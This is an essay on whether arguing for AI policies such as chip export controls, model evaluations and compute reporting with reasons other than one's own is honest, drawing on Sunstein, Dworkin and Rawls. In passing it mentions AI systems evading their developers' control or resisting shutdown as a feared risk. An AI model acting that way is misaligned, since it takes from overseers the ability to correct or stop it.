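# Backing AI policies on reasons others accept: the defense from incompletely theorized agreements

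## The defense, the three policies and the question

Multi-rationale advocacy means arguing for one policy with different reasons for different audiences, or with several reasons at once. It is common in politics, including debates over artificial intelligence (AI). Some people support limits on chip exports, tests of AI models or reports on large training runs mainly because they fear a catastrophe, but argue for them on grounds of national security or harms that AI already causes. Some critics call this dishonest. One defense is that people may agree on a policy without agreeing on why. It draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreements, in which people settle on a result while disagreeing about the deeper theory behind it, and on the philosopher John Rawls's overlapping consensus, in which people with different moral or religious doctrines endorse the same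 political conception of justice, each for their own reasons.

Suppose an advocate at a small policy group fears loss of control, meaning she thinks companies may soon build AI systems that people can no longer correct or shut down. She asks a legislator on an intelligence committee to back a compute reporting bill, which would require companies to tell the government about training runs that use more than a set amount of computation. She tells him that foreign spies may steal the most capable models and that hostile states may use them for cyberattacks, so the government needs to know who is building them. She does not mention loss of control. The legislator, who worries about China and has never thought much about loss of control, agrees to back the bill. Has she misled him?

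She has practical reasons for her choice. Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that President Trump has dismissed existential risks from AI as a "hoax", so a legislator of his party who cites them is contradicting him. The wider public may be no easier to reach this way. Trippenbach and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that engaging people directly on existential risk may not be the best strategy, or even a workable one. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a forum post by a technology founder, cites a randomized trial in which the Social Change Lab had 3,467 British adults read about different AI harms. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100 and human extinction 14. The trial measured what motivates citizens rather than committee members, and it has no bearing on whether a change of reasons is honest.

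### What the policies require

Export controls are government limits on selling advanced AI chips, or the tools that make them, to certain countries. Whoever sells or ships the goods must first get a license, which in the United States comes from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's alert to its clients, reports that the bureau has recently expanded these controls. A license requirement now covers chips for data centers anywhere that provide significant computing power to companies based in China. The bureau has also added requirements for shipments to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, because of the risk that chips sent there end up elsewhere.

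Evaluations are tests of an AI model for dangerous abilities or behavior, before or after release. Here the duty falls on the developer, who may have to run the tests, hire someone else to run them, or hand the model to a government. The degree of compulsion varies widely. The European Commission can now evaluate models before release, restrict access to the market and fine providers, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The White House has asked American developers to voluntarily submit models for cybersecurity testing. A bill from Senator Mark Warner would require them to give the National Security Agency access at least 21 days before release, though King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) notes that the agency could not block the release or order a fix. California's law leaves more to the companies, which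 design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the claims. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, say this approach has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois.

Compute reporting is the lightest of the three policies because it only requires developers, and sometimes the operators of large computing clusters, to provide information. In the European Union, according to the European Commission's summary of the law in *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching a computing threshold, or of learning that it will. The threshold is 10^25 floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps of a training run. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses systemic risk, though the threshold is under review, according to the European Commission's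 *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. The US Commerce Department proposed its own requirement in 2024. In *US proposes requiring reporting for advanced AI, cloud providers*, Shepardson described it as mandatory reporting on computing clusters and on the development of "frontier" models, meaning the most advanced ones.

People with quite different worries can support these policies. The security reason for export controls is the easiest to find. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said in its *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the best American chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy." *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a blog post by someone who works on the controls, also counts among their supporters safety researchers, who think existential risk grows as powerful AI spreads, and protectionists,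 who want to shield American business. The blogger holds a view somewhere between these and also hopes the controls will hinder mass surveillance and other human rights abuses, a reason based on present harms.

Drafters of an evaluation requirement can put several worries into one definition. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a bill that would make large developers assess their models and hire independent auditors. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The legislator and the advocate could each find their own fear on that list. Someone worried about biased hiring software would not, because the definition covers only single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage.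 That person might still want developers to test their products and report the harm those products do.

Compute reporting can be defended on security grounds, which Maginative's *U.S. Commerce Department Proposes New Reporting Rules for Frontier AI Model Providers* traces to fears of theft or misuse by foreign adversaries. It can also be defended as a way to prevent catastrophe. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) want companies to log their computing workloads and disclose how they divide them, so that outsiders could verify a slowdown in AI development. The case from present harms is weaker, because people who object to what data centers do to local water and power supplies want different facts disclosed. Another Warner bill that King & Spalding describe would make large data centers report their water and electricity use whether or not they run any AI.

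### Own reason and offered reason

An advocate's own reason is the consideration that mainly moves her to support a policy. Her offered reason is the one she gives to a particular audience. There is nothing to defend unless the two differ. If they do, how they differ matters, and the visit to the legislator could have gone in four ways.

The advocate may hold both reasons and mention only one. She thinks spies could steal a model, and she would back the bill for that reason alone. She leaves out loss of control because the meeting lasts twenty minutes and the legislator works on theft.

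She may believe the reason she offers but give it little weight. She thinks theft is a real problem, but if it were the only one, she would be working on something else. Nothing she tells the legislator is false, but he may well overestimate how much theft matters to her.

She may think the reason she offers is unsound. Perhaps she has concluded that a government register would do nothing to prevent theft and might even give spies a list of targets. She makes the argument anyway because she expects it to persuade him.

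She may also deny her own reason. The legislator asks whether this is really about runaway AI, and she says no. Denial differs from the other cases, which depend on what she thinks of the security argument, and it can accompany any of them. An advocate who sincerely believes her case about theft can still lie about her other reasons for coming to the meeting.

These policies are hard to tell apart from outside, and advocates may be vague about which one they follow. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), a forum post urging more advocacy on catastrophic risk, complains that policymakers are "still worried about the wrong risks." That could mean that the risks they worry about are real but minor, or that their worries are mistaken. The post's remedy is to wake policymakers up to catastrophic risk. An advocate who agreed with its diagnosis but chose to appeal to policymakers'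 existing worries would have to decide which of the two she meant before she could know whether she believed her own pitch.

### The defense in four steps

The defense of the advocate's conduct runs as follows.

1. People may legitimately agree on a policy while disagreeing about why.
2. Such agreement does not oblige them to argue their deepest reasons.
3. This policy is supported by reasons that each party can accept.
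4. So backing it on those reasons misrepresents nothing.

Few people would dispute the opening claim in its general form. Legislatures pass laws by counting votes, and the members who vote for a law don't need to have the same motives. The claim would fail if some political philosophers are right that a law that binds everyone needs a justification that everyone shares. It would also fail wherever the reason is part of what people are deciding, as when a court's reasoning governs later cases. People who reach an agreement of this sort usually know that they disagree about the theory and set the disagreement aside. The visit to the legislator is different, because he supposes that he and the advocate want the bill for the same reason, and she has given him no hint of another. An argument that permits people to leave a disagreement unresolved does not by itself permit one of them to hide it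 from the other.

Step 2 is safe if it means only that agreement by itself creates no duty to explain one's convictions. But such a duty can arise in other ways. The legislator may ask a direct question, the advocate may be testifying as an expert and so owe a fuller account than a lobbyist would, or the subject may be too serious for silence. Leahy and Gabe, in an essay addressed to the AI safety community, call for "the norm of publicly stating our true beliefs about grave matters". By that norm, someone who expects a catastrophe and talks only about model theft is failing the public, regardless of what she owes the legislator.

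Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, attacks the practice more directly in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* He objects to people who hide their fear of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, and talk about job loss or bioterrorism instead. He calls this dishonest, and adds that it is probably unnecessary, leads to the wrong remedies and may not be possible in the time available. Only the charge of dishonesty bears on step 2. The other objections, if correct, would make the practice unwise, but an advocate could accept them and still maintain that she had wronged nobody. As evidence that candor works, Soares describes his own meetings, including dinners where guests raised AI-assisted terrorism and an elected official replied that he was far more afraid of superintelligence. Officials who accept such invitations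 are probably more receptive than most. Soares also grants that the issues overlap to some degree and that advocates can build support by pointing out where. An advocate who believes both of her reasons could do that if she was willing to mention both.

Each policy must be judged separately on whether reasons acceptable to each party support it. A reason may not support the measure it is offered for, or may support a different measure with the same name. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, calls capability evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) "a weak substitute" for the established testing that shows whether a military system is fit for its purpose. Its researchers and an advocate who fears loss of control could both say they favor testing AI models, then discover when drafting the policy that they meant different tests.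 The judgment also depends on who counts as a party. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* warns American researchers against assuming that Chinese colleagues who share their fear of catastrophe will accept the controls, since the controls also determine who gets the chips.

The third step is also ambiguous. It may mean that each party accepts some reason for the policy, with the advocate worried about loss of control and the legislator about theft. Almost any coalition meets that condition, even one in which the advocate thinks the theft argument is nonsense. Or it may mean that both parties accept the reason the advocate offers. Step 4 depends on this stronger reading, because nobody can sincerely back a policy on the basis of a reason she rejects. But on that reading, the third step is false whenever the advocate thinks the reason she offers is unsound.

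Even if all of that holds, the conclusion could still fail. Someone who backs a bill on a stated ground may convey that the ground is good, that she believes it, that it motivates her, and that she has left out nothing her listener would want to know. The advocate who holds both reasons is truthful about the merits and her beliefs, and close to truthful about her motives. If she gives the offered reason little weight, her listener may misjudge her motives, and it then matters whether he thought she was describing herself or only the bill. Even though they agree on the bill, she misrepresents her beliefs if she thinks the offered reason is unsound, and she tells him something false if she denies having her own reason.

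Opponents of the chip controls have treated their supporters' motives as relevant. When senators proposed in 2025 to make chipmakers offer their products to American buyers before Chinese ones, Nvidia, which stood to lose sales, blamed the idea on "A.I. doomers", according to *Nvidia comes out swinging as Congress weighs limits on China*, while the sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, called it "America First." Nvidia had already said that an earlier export rule rested on "doomer science fiction", as Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* reports. Such accusations don't change the strength of the security argument, but it still helps the legislator to know the advocate's own reason. He will rely on her for things he cannot easily check, such as where the bill should set its threshold or which exemptions are harmless. Someone worried about theft and someone worried about loss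 of control may answer those questions differently, and he has no way of knowing which of them is advising him.

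## Sunstein on agreeing about a result without agreeing about the reasons

The first two steps of the defense come largely from Sunstein, who was writing about judges. Appeals court judges may disagree about what liberty or equality requires, but they still have to decide the case in front of them, usually soon, and then sit together on the next one. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, his Tanner Lectures at Harvard, Sunstein (1994) argued that people so divided can still produce law because they agree on who wins and on a modest reason for it, and leave the larger questions unresolved. Sunstein (1995) described the same method in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, an article in the *Harvard Law Review*. Judges explain a decision no more abstractly than the case requires, and when they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular.

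Many political philosophers have hoped that people who disagree about particular questions can agree on abstract principles. Sunstein reads Rawls's overlapping consensus as an example of this hope. He accepts that such agreement sometimes occurs, but he is more interested in how often people agree about a case when they could never agree about the principle.

### Three kinds of agreement

People can leave an agreement incomplete at different levels. Sometimes they settle on a general principle and leave its applications open. For example, they accept that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion, or they favor racial equality but disagree about affirmative action. After communism, drafters in Eastern Europe adopted constitutions with abstract provisions whose meaning people went on to dispute. American legislators have created large regulatory agencies and required that their rules be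 "feasible" or "reasonable", which leaves the hard choices to officials who took no part in the agreement.

Sometimes people agree only on a mid-level principle. They may agree that government must not discriminate by race without sharing a theory of equality or agreeing on what the principle requires in particular cases, such as whether a prison may separate inmates by race when tensions are severe. They may also agree that government can restrict speech only when it poses a clear and present danger. Some accept this principle because of its good consequences and others because they think people have a right to speak, and they may still disagree about whether it lets officials stop a particular speech by a member of the Ku Klux Klan.

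Sunstein is mainly interested in agreement on a particular outcome and a low-level reason for it. He uses "outcome" to mean a judgment about who wins a case. "Low-level" is a comparative term, like "big" or "old". A reason is low-level if nobody presents it as following from a large theory of what is right or good, and people with different theories can accept it. Two judges can agree that a speed limit of 60 miles per hour makes sense, and that it applies to a driver named Jones, without having much of a theory of criminal punishment. Sunstein thinks judges who have no such theory, or who find arguments about theory confusing or annoying, may still know the right answer, just as people know that bee stings hurt without knowing why.

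The defense of multi-rationale advocacy relies on agreement about outcomes, since it concerns people who back the same bill. But Sunstein is not entirely consistent about how much such people share. He defines an incompletely theorized agreement as one on both a result and a narrow explanation of it, but in some of his examples people agree only on the result. For instance, he imagines judges who all want to uphold *Roe v. Wade*, the abortion decision that the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. One wants to respect precedent, another thinks the decision protects women's equality, another thinks it protects privacy, and another thinks that bans on abortion do little to protect fetuses. These judges could vote together but would struggle to write an opinion they could all sign. The defense's third step is ambiguous in the same way. Sunstein's definition fits the stronger reading, on which everyone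 accepts the reason offered, while his *Roe* example fits only the weaker one.

### Endangered species and criminal sentences

Sunstein's simplest example is the protection of endangered species. One supporter thinks people have obligations to other species or to nature as such. Another thinks ecosystems become less stable as species disappear, and a third hopes that an obscure plant will yield a medicine. All three can support the same law without first converting one another. Sunstein gives similar lists of reasons for protecting labor unions from coercion by employers, and for making people pay for certain kinds of harm even when they were not careless.

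A hard case could still divide the supporters of the species law. Suppose a planned dam would wipe out a small fish that has no known medical use and whose loss would not disturb the river. The supporter who believes in obligations to species would want to stop the dam, while the other two would have much less reason to. Sunstein can accept this, since he claims only that they agree on the law, not on every application of it.

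The United States Sentencing Commission had a harder task when it wrote its guidelines for federal judges in the 1980s. Sunstein relies on the account of Stephen Breyer, one of its seven members and later a Supreme Court justice. Some people urged the commission to rank crimes by how much punishment they deserved, but the commissioners disagreed about the ranking. Sunstein also sees a risk that sentences would have kept climbing, because some commissioner could always insist that the crime under discussion was worse than those already on the list. Other people urged the commission to choose sentences that would deter enough crime to justify them. But nobody had evidence connecting small differences in punishment to differences in crime, and Sunstein doubts that all seven members would have accepted deterrence as the only purpose of sentencing.

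So the commission gave up on theory. Breyer asked aloud why it had not rationalized the whole system, and answered, "The short answer to that is: we couldn't." The commission instead based its guidelines mainly on the average sentences that judges had been handing down, which removed the most extreme sentences. Where the commissioners wanted to depart from past practice, they gave specific and fairly modest reasons.

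The commissioners did more than count votes. They shared a reason for their method, which was that past practice could guide them where theory had failed. But the method could not guarantee good sentences, because an average preserves any biases the judges had. Sunstein admits that the commission may have built in judgments that rested on ignorance, confusion or prejudice.

A shared low-level reason also helps to decide the next case. In one of Sunstein's examples, the law set a thirty-year minimum sentence for anyone who used a firearm in connection with a drug sale, and a man named Smith traded a gun for cocaine. Both sides of the Supreme Court could agree that pointing a gun at someone during a drug deal would count as using it. The majority held that trading one counted too, because the trade endangered lives by putting a gun into circulation among criminals. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented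 because he thought the law was about using guns as weapons, and Smith had not threatened to shoot anyone. Sunstein agrees with Scalia. Neither side needed a theory of punishment, but they reached opposite verdicts because they disagreed about why the law existed. People who support a rule for different low-level reasons may find that they disagree about what it covers the first time it is hard to apply.

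### The seven considerations

Much of Sunstein's account of these agreements is descriptive. He thinks they are everywhere in Anglo-American law and that few people have noticed. The fact that judges commonly rely on them does not show that they should, so he also offers seven considerations in favor of the practice. Some apply to anyone who has to reach decisions with people of different views, and others depend on how courts work.

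Incompletely theorized agreements allow people to reach decisions without a common theory. Society would be far less stable if every dispute reopened its largest disagreements. This applies to legislatures as well as courts, but judges are under more pressure because they usually have to decide the case, while legislators can let a bill die in committee.

Second, people find it easier to live together and show each other respect when they avoid unnecessary fights over fundamentals. Sunstein says this is true in ordinary life and even more so for judges.

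His third consideration is that general theories are usually too crude. Free speech serves several values, and a theory based only on autonomy, or only on democracy, will conflict with judgments about particular cases that people have good reason to keep. This is a reason for anyone, not only judges, to doubt large theories, including their own, so it may not persuade someone who remains confident in hers.

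The fourth argument is that when judges rule against people on modest grounds, the losers can obey the ruling without giving up their ideals, and they may win next time. Sunstein says that such people "lose a decision, but not the world." The argument depends partly on the fact that courts publish official reasons that guide later decisions. A legislature often passes a law without settling on one official reason, so the losing side has less cause to fear that the law has condemned its whole outlook.

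Fifth, modest agreements leave room for moral views to change. Sunstein's example is constitutional equality, where judges have gradually reconsidered whether discrimination based on sex, disability or sexual orientation resembles racial discrimination. If they had adopted a complete theory at the start, they might have tied the law to what people believed then. Legislators need this protection less because they can amend a law when their views change.

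The sixth is that people have limited time and ability. Working out a full theory may be too hard for a busy judge, a legislator or most citizens. These limits excuse people from developing a theory, but they are a much weaker excuse for someone who already has one and prefers not to mention it.

The seventh applies only to legal judgments, not to arguments for a new bill, because judges have to treat earlier decisions as fixed points, even ones they think mistaken. An ambitious thinker who wanted all of the law to fit together would probably have to disregard many of those decisions, whereas a judge who reasons modestly can leave them in place.

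### A theory for people in a particular role

Sunstein calls his theory a "role-specific account of public reason", meaning an account of the reasons people in a particular role should use to justify public decisions. Besides the seven considerations, his case for restraint rests on other facts about judges. Judges lack the means to carry out large social reforms, so a court that announces an ambitious theory may fail to change much. They often cannot foresee how changing one rule will affect the rest of the system, or correct the damage afterward. Above all, American federal judges do not answer to voters, and Sunstein thinks precedent and modest reasoning help keep them within proper limits.

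None of this applies to democratic politics, where Sunstein sees no taboo on large theories of what is right or good. He says such theories played a part in the Civil War, the New Deal, the women's movement and the environmental movement. An advocate who began her meeting with a legislator by talking about loss of control would therefore not break any rule of Sunstein's, but he would not necessarily fault her for choosing a narrower subject either. He says that incompletely theorized agreements have an important place in democratic debate, and that citizens, who also have little time and have to live together, should avoid unnecessary controversy over fundamental commitments. But he mentions this extension to politics only briefly, and he does not work out what it would require of someone trying to persuade.

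Sunstein also says that people can agree on something unjust or mistaken. A rule that nobody under twenty may work would be bad even if everyone agreed on what it meant. Officials might all accept an analogy between same-sex marriage and marriage between an uncle and a niece, and all be wrong. South Africa's government could have run apartheid in full accordance with the rule of law. If Sunstein is right, supporters of a compute reporting bill may work together without a common theory, but they still have to show that the bill is worth passing.

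### Silence between people who know they disagree

Sunstein says that people who disagree deeply about the Middle East, pornography or gay marriage sometimes "agree not to discuss that issue much" as a way of showing respect and deferring to each other's convictions. They can make such an agreement only if they know that they disagree. Suppose a dinner guest avoids the subject of abortion because she and her host both know they disagree about it. Her silence spares them a quarrel. But if the host wrongly assumes that she shares his opinion, her silence leaves him with a false belief. She may have a good excuse for staying silent, but he has not agreed to avoid the subject, because he does not know that they disagree.

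In Sunstein's examples from the courts, too, judges avoid attacking a belief that someone else holds deeply. He would like judges who uphold *Roe* to do so without denying that a fetus is a human being, and judges who strike down the death penalty to do so without calling it brutal. An advocate who says nothing about loss of control, by contrast, is usually protecting her chance of success. The legislator has never thought much about the subject, so it is hard to see which of his deepest commitments she would offend by raising it. Sunstein adds that disagreeing with people can itself be respectful, and that it is appropriate to challenge even their defining commitments when these rest on demonstrable errors of fact or logic. Forecasts about AI are seldom demonstrable in that sense, but they are more like questions of fact than like the religious and moral convictions he wants judges to leave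 alone.

Judges come closer to concealment in what they leave out of their written opinions. Sunstein notes that they almost always give reasons, but they do not offer a full theory of what ultimately accounts for the result. A judge might sign an opinion without her colleagues ever learning what she thinks about the foundations of the law. This could leave people ignorant of her views, but it would mislead few of them, because lawyers know that a joint opinion contains what its signers could agree on and not everything that moved each judge. The legislator in the earlier example has no comparable reason to assume that the advocate is leaving something out.

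Sunstein's argument about the death penalty shows how someone can offer a widely acceptable reason without hiding another. Sunstein thinks the strongest objection to the penalty is that no human institution can administer it accurately enough, and he suggests that if people with different views ever agree to abolish it, they will do so because of evidence of errors. Someone who opposes execution because it is brutal could sincerely make this argument to a listener who doesn't object to execution itself. She could also tell him that she thinks it brutal without weakening the argument about errors. He might want to know this, because if courts ever became accurate enough to satisfy him, she would still oppose the penalty and he would not.

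In a footnote, Sunstein says that people with different rationales may behave strategically when each wants his own to become law. He mentions bargaining between officials who want a broad theory to accompany a decision and officials who want a narrow one, but sets these problems aside as beyond the scope of the lectures. He neither approves nor condemns silence that hides a disagreement from someone who would want to know about it. An advocate would need another argument to justify such silence, perhaps the ordinary view that people do not have to volunteer all their motives.

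### Dworkin's objection

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to this approach in *In Praise of Theory* (1997). He argued that when a judge says what the law is on a disputed point, she is claiming that some principle best justifies the surrounding law. Others can always challenge that claim, for example by pointing out that the principle conflicts with one judges rely on elsewhere. She then has to find a more general justification that settles the conflict, a movement Dworkin called "justificatory ascent". He did not expect judges to work out a complete philosophy before deciding a case, since lawyers ordinarily start with the problem in front of them and look only as far as they need to. But they cannot know in advance how far that will be, so he thought a judge cannot sensibly resolve to stay at a low level of theory.

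One of his examples concerned patients injured by a drug that many companies had made. A patient could not show which company had made her pills, and the law normally makes people pay only for harm they caused. To decide whether the companies should divide the cost according to how much of the drug each sold, a judge has to do more than repeat that earlier cases required proof of causation. She has to ask why the law requires it, and whether that reason still holds when nobody can supply the proof.

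Dworkin also distinguished how judges with different theories may cooperate from how each of them should think. He could accept that they may reach the same result for different reasons, but this does not mean that any of them should do without a theory. A judge whose colleagues disagree with her still has to decide whether her own reasons are good.

Sunstein replied in the same volume of the *Arizona State Law Journal*, in *From Theory to Practice* (1997). He had already set out his main disagreements with Dworkin in the Tanner Lectures, where he discussed Dworkin's earlier book *Law's Empire* and its imaginary judge, Hercules, who seeks a comprehensive theory of each area of law. Dworkin thought that ordinary judges do the same kind of work as Hercules, only less completely. Sunstein argued that an ordinary judge has a different job and is "no Hercules with less time on his hands". Her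 job includes working with colleagues who reject her theory and respecting decisions that she would not have made. Many people wrote those decisions over a long period, in response to different problems, and Sunstein thinks nobody could fit them all into one theory without discarding many of them. He also argued that the legitimacy of a judge's rulings depends on just institutions, above all democratic ones, rather than on her consistency.

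Sunstein conceded part of the objection, though. A judge who compares one case with another relies on a principle, and the principle may be wrong. Modest reasoning can also produce areas of law that make sense separately but conflict with each other. He therefore accepted that judges must sometimes reason more abstractly "in order to decide justly, or in order to decide at all."

After that concession the two positions are fairly close. Dworkin's judge looks for a deeper justification when someone challenges her principle, and Sunstein's judge does so when she cannot decide the case properly without one. They still differ over how a judge may respond when someone asks her for a deeper justification. Sunstein would often let her answer that the case does not require one. Dworkin would reply that this answer is itself a claim about the law, which she may have to defend.

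Sunstein's replies are strongest where precedent and the limits of judicial authority matter, and an advocate in a legislator's office can appeal to neither. If the legislator asks her why stealing an AI model is so much worse than stealing any other trade secret, she may be able to answer by citing cyberattacks by hostile states. If he then asks why the government should treat these models differently from other dangerous software, her honest answer may include the risk of losing control of AI. Dworkin's point is that, before the meeting, she could not have ruled out having to give this reason.

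Sunstein continued to prefer modest rulings. *Testing Minimalism* (Sunstein, 2005) describes judges who decide one case without trying to settle related ones, and who avoid taking sides in foundational debates about law and politics. They accept the drawbacks of leaving questions open because they tend to think that resolving a hard question too early is riskier.

Sunstein does think theory is needed to defend the practice of seeking incompletely theorized agreements. People need some reason to seek them, and he says that the defense "cannot itself be incompletely theorized." It rests on general claims about disagreement, respect and the proper role of courts. Someone who thinks the law should express a single theory of justice will reject those claims, and Sunstein expects the resulting argument to depend on abstract and controversial questions.

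## Rawls on overlapping consensus and arguing from other people's premises

Rawls assumed that people in a free country will keep holding conflicting religious, philosophical and moral views. Unlike Sunstein, he looked for agreement on the principles of a democratic constitution, and expected people who shared those principles to still disagree about particular results. He also set out rules for arguing with people who reject one's premises, and these rules apply more directly to the advocate's conduct than anything in Sunstein.

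In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls (1997) calls a broad religious, philosophical or moral view a comprehensive doctrine. A political conception of justice covers only society's main institutions, and people can present it without relying on any comprehensive doctrine. The conceptions he has in mind list certain basic rights and liberties, give them special priority, and guarantee everyone the means to use them. An overlapping consensus exists when people with different comprehensive doctrines all endorse such a conception, each for reasons from their own doctrine.

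One of Rawls's examples comes from Abdullahi Ahmed An-Na'im, who argued that Muslims should base their reading of Shari'a, or divine law, on Muhammad's earlier teachings in Mecca rather than his later ones in Medina. An-Na'im said that Shari'a, read this way, supports constitutional democracy, religious freedom and the equality of men and women. He added that non-Muslims might have secular reasons for the same principles, and that "each may have his or her own reasons for coming to that agreement." Rawls calls this a perfect example of overlapping consensus.

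An-Na'im's remark closely resembles the first step of the defense, but he was writing about the principles of a constitution, including complete equality between people of different faiths. A compute reporting bill is not a conception of justice, and people can support it without sharing one. For example, an official who wants the government to monitor every computer in the country could also vote for it.

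Rawls sought agreement at such a high level because he wanted a political conception to be complete, meaning that its values, taken together, could answer nearly all fundamental political questions. He thought citizens debating those questions should first work out such a conception and then argue from it. If they went straight from their own doctrine to a favored principle or institution, their arguments would be "too immediate and fragmentary." The supporters of the endangered species law in Sunstein's example do something close to this, since each moves directly from a belief about nature or medicine to the statute. But Rawls accepted that people who share a conception may still disagree about particular results, such as public money for church schools, and that on abortion they will have to vote and then treat the outcome as legitimate.

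### Consensus and truce

Where Catholics and Protestants tolerated each other in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, they did so because neither side could win. Each would have imposed its own faith if it had been able to. Rawls calls this a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps only while the balance of power or interest makes it worth keeping. He imagines a society of many faiths that all have this attitude and expect their relative numbers to stay about the same. It might have a constitution much like the American one, and its citizens might even debate politics in terms of shared values, but only to avoid provoking one another.

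From outside, a society with a modus vivendi could look just like one with an overlapping consensus. But if one faith gained a large majority, members who had tolerated the others only because those were the best terms available would have no reason to continue. In an overlapping consensus they would still have a reason, because they thought toleration was right. This is why Rawls requires each party to have moral reasons for its support, though those reasons can differ. A believer may say that God sets these limits to our liberty, while a secular citizen may appeal to fairness.

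His second example shows that moral support can also be too conditional. Some citizens accept constitutional liberties as moral principles, but only as long as their own doctrine keeps its influence. If it began to lose followers, they would resist or disobey the law, even though their freedom was fully secure. Rawls says such a society lacks stability "for the right reasons". He asks people to support the constitution even if their doctrine declines under it.

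A coalition behind a bill does not have to meet this standard. Suppose people who fear loss of control become strong enough to pass a ban on large training runs, and the advocate abandons the reporting bill to support the ban. Her former ally, a senator who cares mainly about national security, opposes the ban because he thinks China would pull ahead. He may be annoyed, but Rawls asks people only to give up hope of rewriting the constitution in favor of their own doctrine, and they may still try to win the next vote. Rawls says that Catholics who lose a vote on abortion, for example, may go on arguing against it. The senator might instead leave the coalition first, if companies secured their models so well that he no longer worried about theft. He would then be responding to a change in the facts rather than in the balance of power. It is therefore misleading to dismiss an alliance between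 security hawks and safety advocates as a modus vivendi, or to praise it as an overlapping consensus.

### Public justification, declaration and conjecture

Rawls's account of how people should argue is more useful to the defense. He defines public justification as reasoning correctly from premises that the speaker accepts and thinks others could reasonably accept, to conclusions that she thinks they could also accept. He adds that people exercise political power properly only if they sincerely believe that the reasons they would offer for doing so are sufficient.

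The advocate could put her case about stolen models to the senator in this way, adding that the government can't protect models it doesn't know about. She would be appealing to a political value, since Rawls's examples of such values include "the common defense", a phrase from the preamble to the US Constitution. If she believes what she says and thinks it justifies the bill, she has given a public justification, even if the risk of theft isn't why she came to the senator.

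Rawls also considers the objection that people should always present the reasons they think are true or fundamental. He rejects it because people with different doctrines would then have no common basis for political argument. He accepts that citizens may regard their political reasons as superficial and their religious or philosophical ones as deep, and sees no conflict as long as both support the same judgment. This reply helps the defense more than anything else in the article, and it partly answers Leahy and Gabe's proposed norm of publicly stating one's true beliefs about grave matters.

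The requirement of sufficiency sets a limit. If the advocate thinks the risk of theft would justify only a voluntary scheme, and only the risk of losing control would justify a legal duty, she cannot offer theft as the justification for the bill. But she doesn't have to care about theft as much as the senator does. Rawls warns that political values must not be "puppets manipulated from behind the scenes by comprehensive doctrines", yet his only test for this is whether the resulting ranking of values is unreasonable. She passes even if her fear of losing control leads her to stress theft more than she otherwise would, as long as a reasonable person could give theft that much weight.

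A debate in Virginia in 1784 and 1785 shows why it helps to argue from political values. Patrick Henry wanted the state to support teachers of Christianity. He argued that Christian knowledge improves morals and preserves the peace, and does not seem to have argued that it was good in itself. James Madison could answer that argument however much Henry's faith motivated him. He replied that an orderly society did not need an established church, and pointed to Pennsylvania, which had prospered without one. The senator could test the advocate's argument in the same way, by asking whether a reporting requirement would have helped prevent any past theft.

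In a declaration, the speaker states her own doctrine without expecting others to share it, and shows how it leads her to endorse the shared political conception. The advocate might say: "I work on this because I think companies may build systems that nobody can shut down. You may not believe that, but I want you to know how I came to support this bill." Rawls does not generally require people to make declarations, but he thinks they reassure others. If a dispute over public support for church schools leads each side to doubt the other's loyalty to the constitution, for example, he thinks it wise for all sides to explain how their doctrines support its basic values. The debate over chip exports has produced similar suspicions, as when Nvidia blamed a proposal on "A.I. doomers", an accusation that has less force against someone who has already said what she fears.

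A declaration does not replace a public justification. Citizens may bring their doctrines into political debate at any time, provided they give sufficient political reasons in due course, a condition Rawls calls the proviso. He leaves open whether they must meet it on the same day or later, but insists that they do so in good faith. The advocate could therefore raise loss of control first and theft afterward.

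Conjecture means arguing from what one believes are other people's doctrines to show them that, despite what they might think, they can endorse a reasonable political conception. Suppose the senator opposes the reporting bill because he distrusts regulation. The advocate might say, "I don't share your view of government. As I understand it, you think government's first job is defense, and I think this bill is part of that job. Tell me if I have misunderstood you." Rawls requires conjecture to be "sincere and not manipulative." The speaker must explain her intentions openly and say that she does not assert the premises she is arguing from. For Rawls, the purpose is to clear up a misunderstanding, which may be partly her own.

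An advocate who thinks the theft argument is unsound cannot use it as a public justification, but she can use it as a conjecture. She would have to say something like, "I doubt that a register would stop any spies. You think it would, and if you're right, you should support this bill." Few lobbyists would want to say this. But if she leaves out her doubt and makes the argument in her own voice, the senator will assume that she believes it.

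### The ethics of conjecture

Schwartzman (2012), in *The Ethics of Reasoning from Conjecture*, develops Rawls's brief remarks into a method for the difficult case in which someone accepts that public reasons favor a law but thinks her religion overrides them. Repeating the public reasons will not help, but an argument from within her religion might. Schwartzman considers the objections that such arguments are insincere, that they are a form of cultural imperialism, and that the people who make them lack the authority to interpret someone else's beliefs.

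The charge of insincerity is much weaker if the speaker says that she does not hold the premises she is arguing from. But she can still mislead by being selective. For example, the advocate may know that the senator's distrust of government also gives him a strong reason to oppose the bill, yet mention only the part of his outlook that supports it.

Cultural imperialism is a more natural worry when members of a dominant group tell a minority what its own religion requires. There is little reason to worry about it when an advocate argues from a senator's premises, but there would be more if the advocate told Chinese researchers that their own commitment to safety obliged them to accept American export controls.

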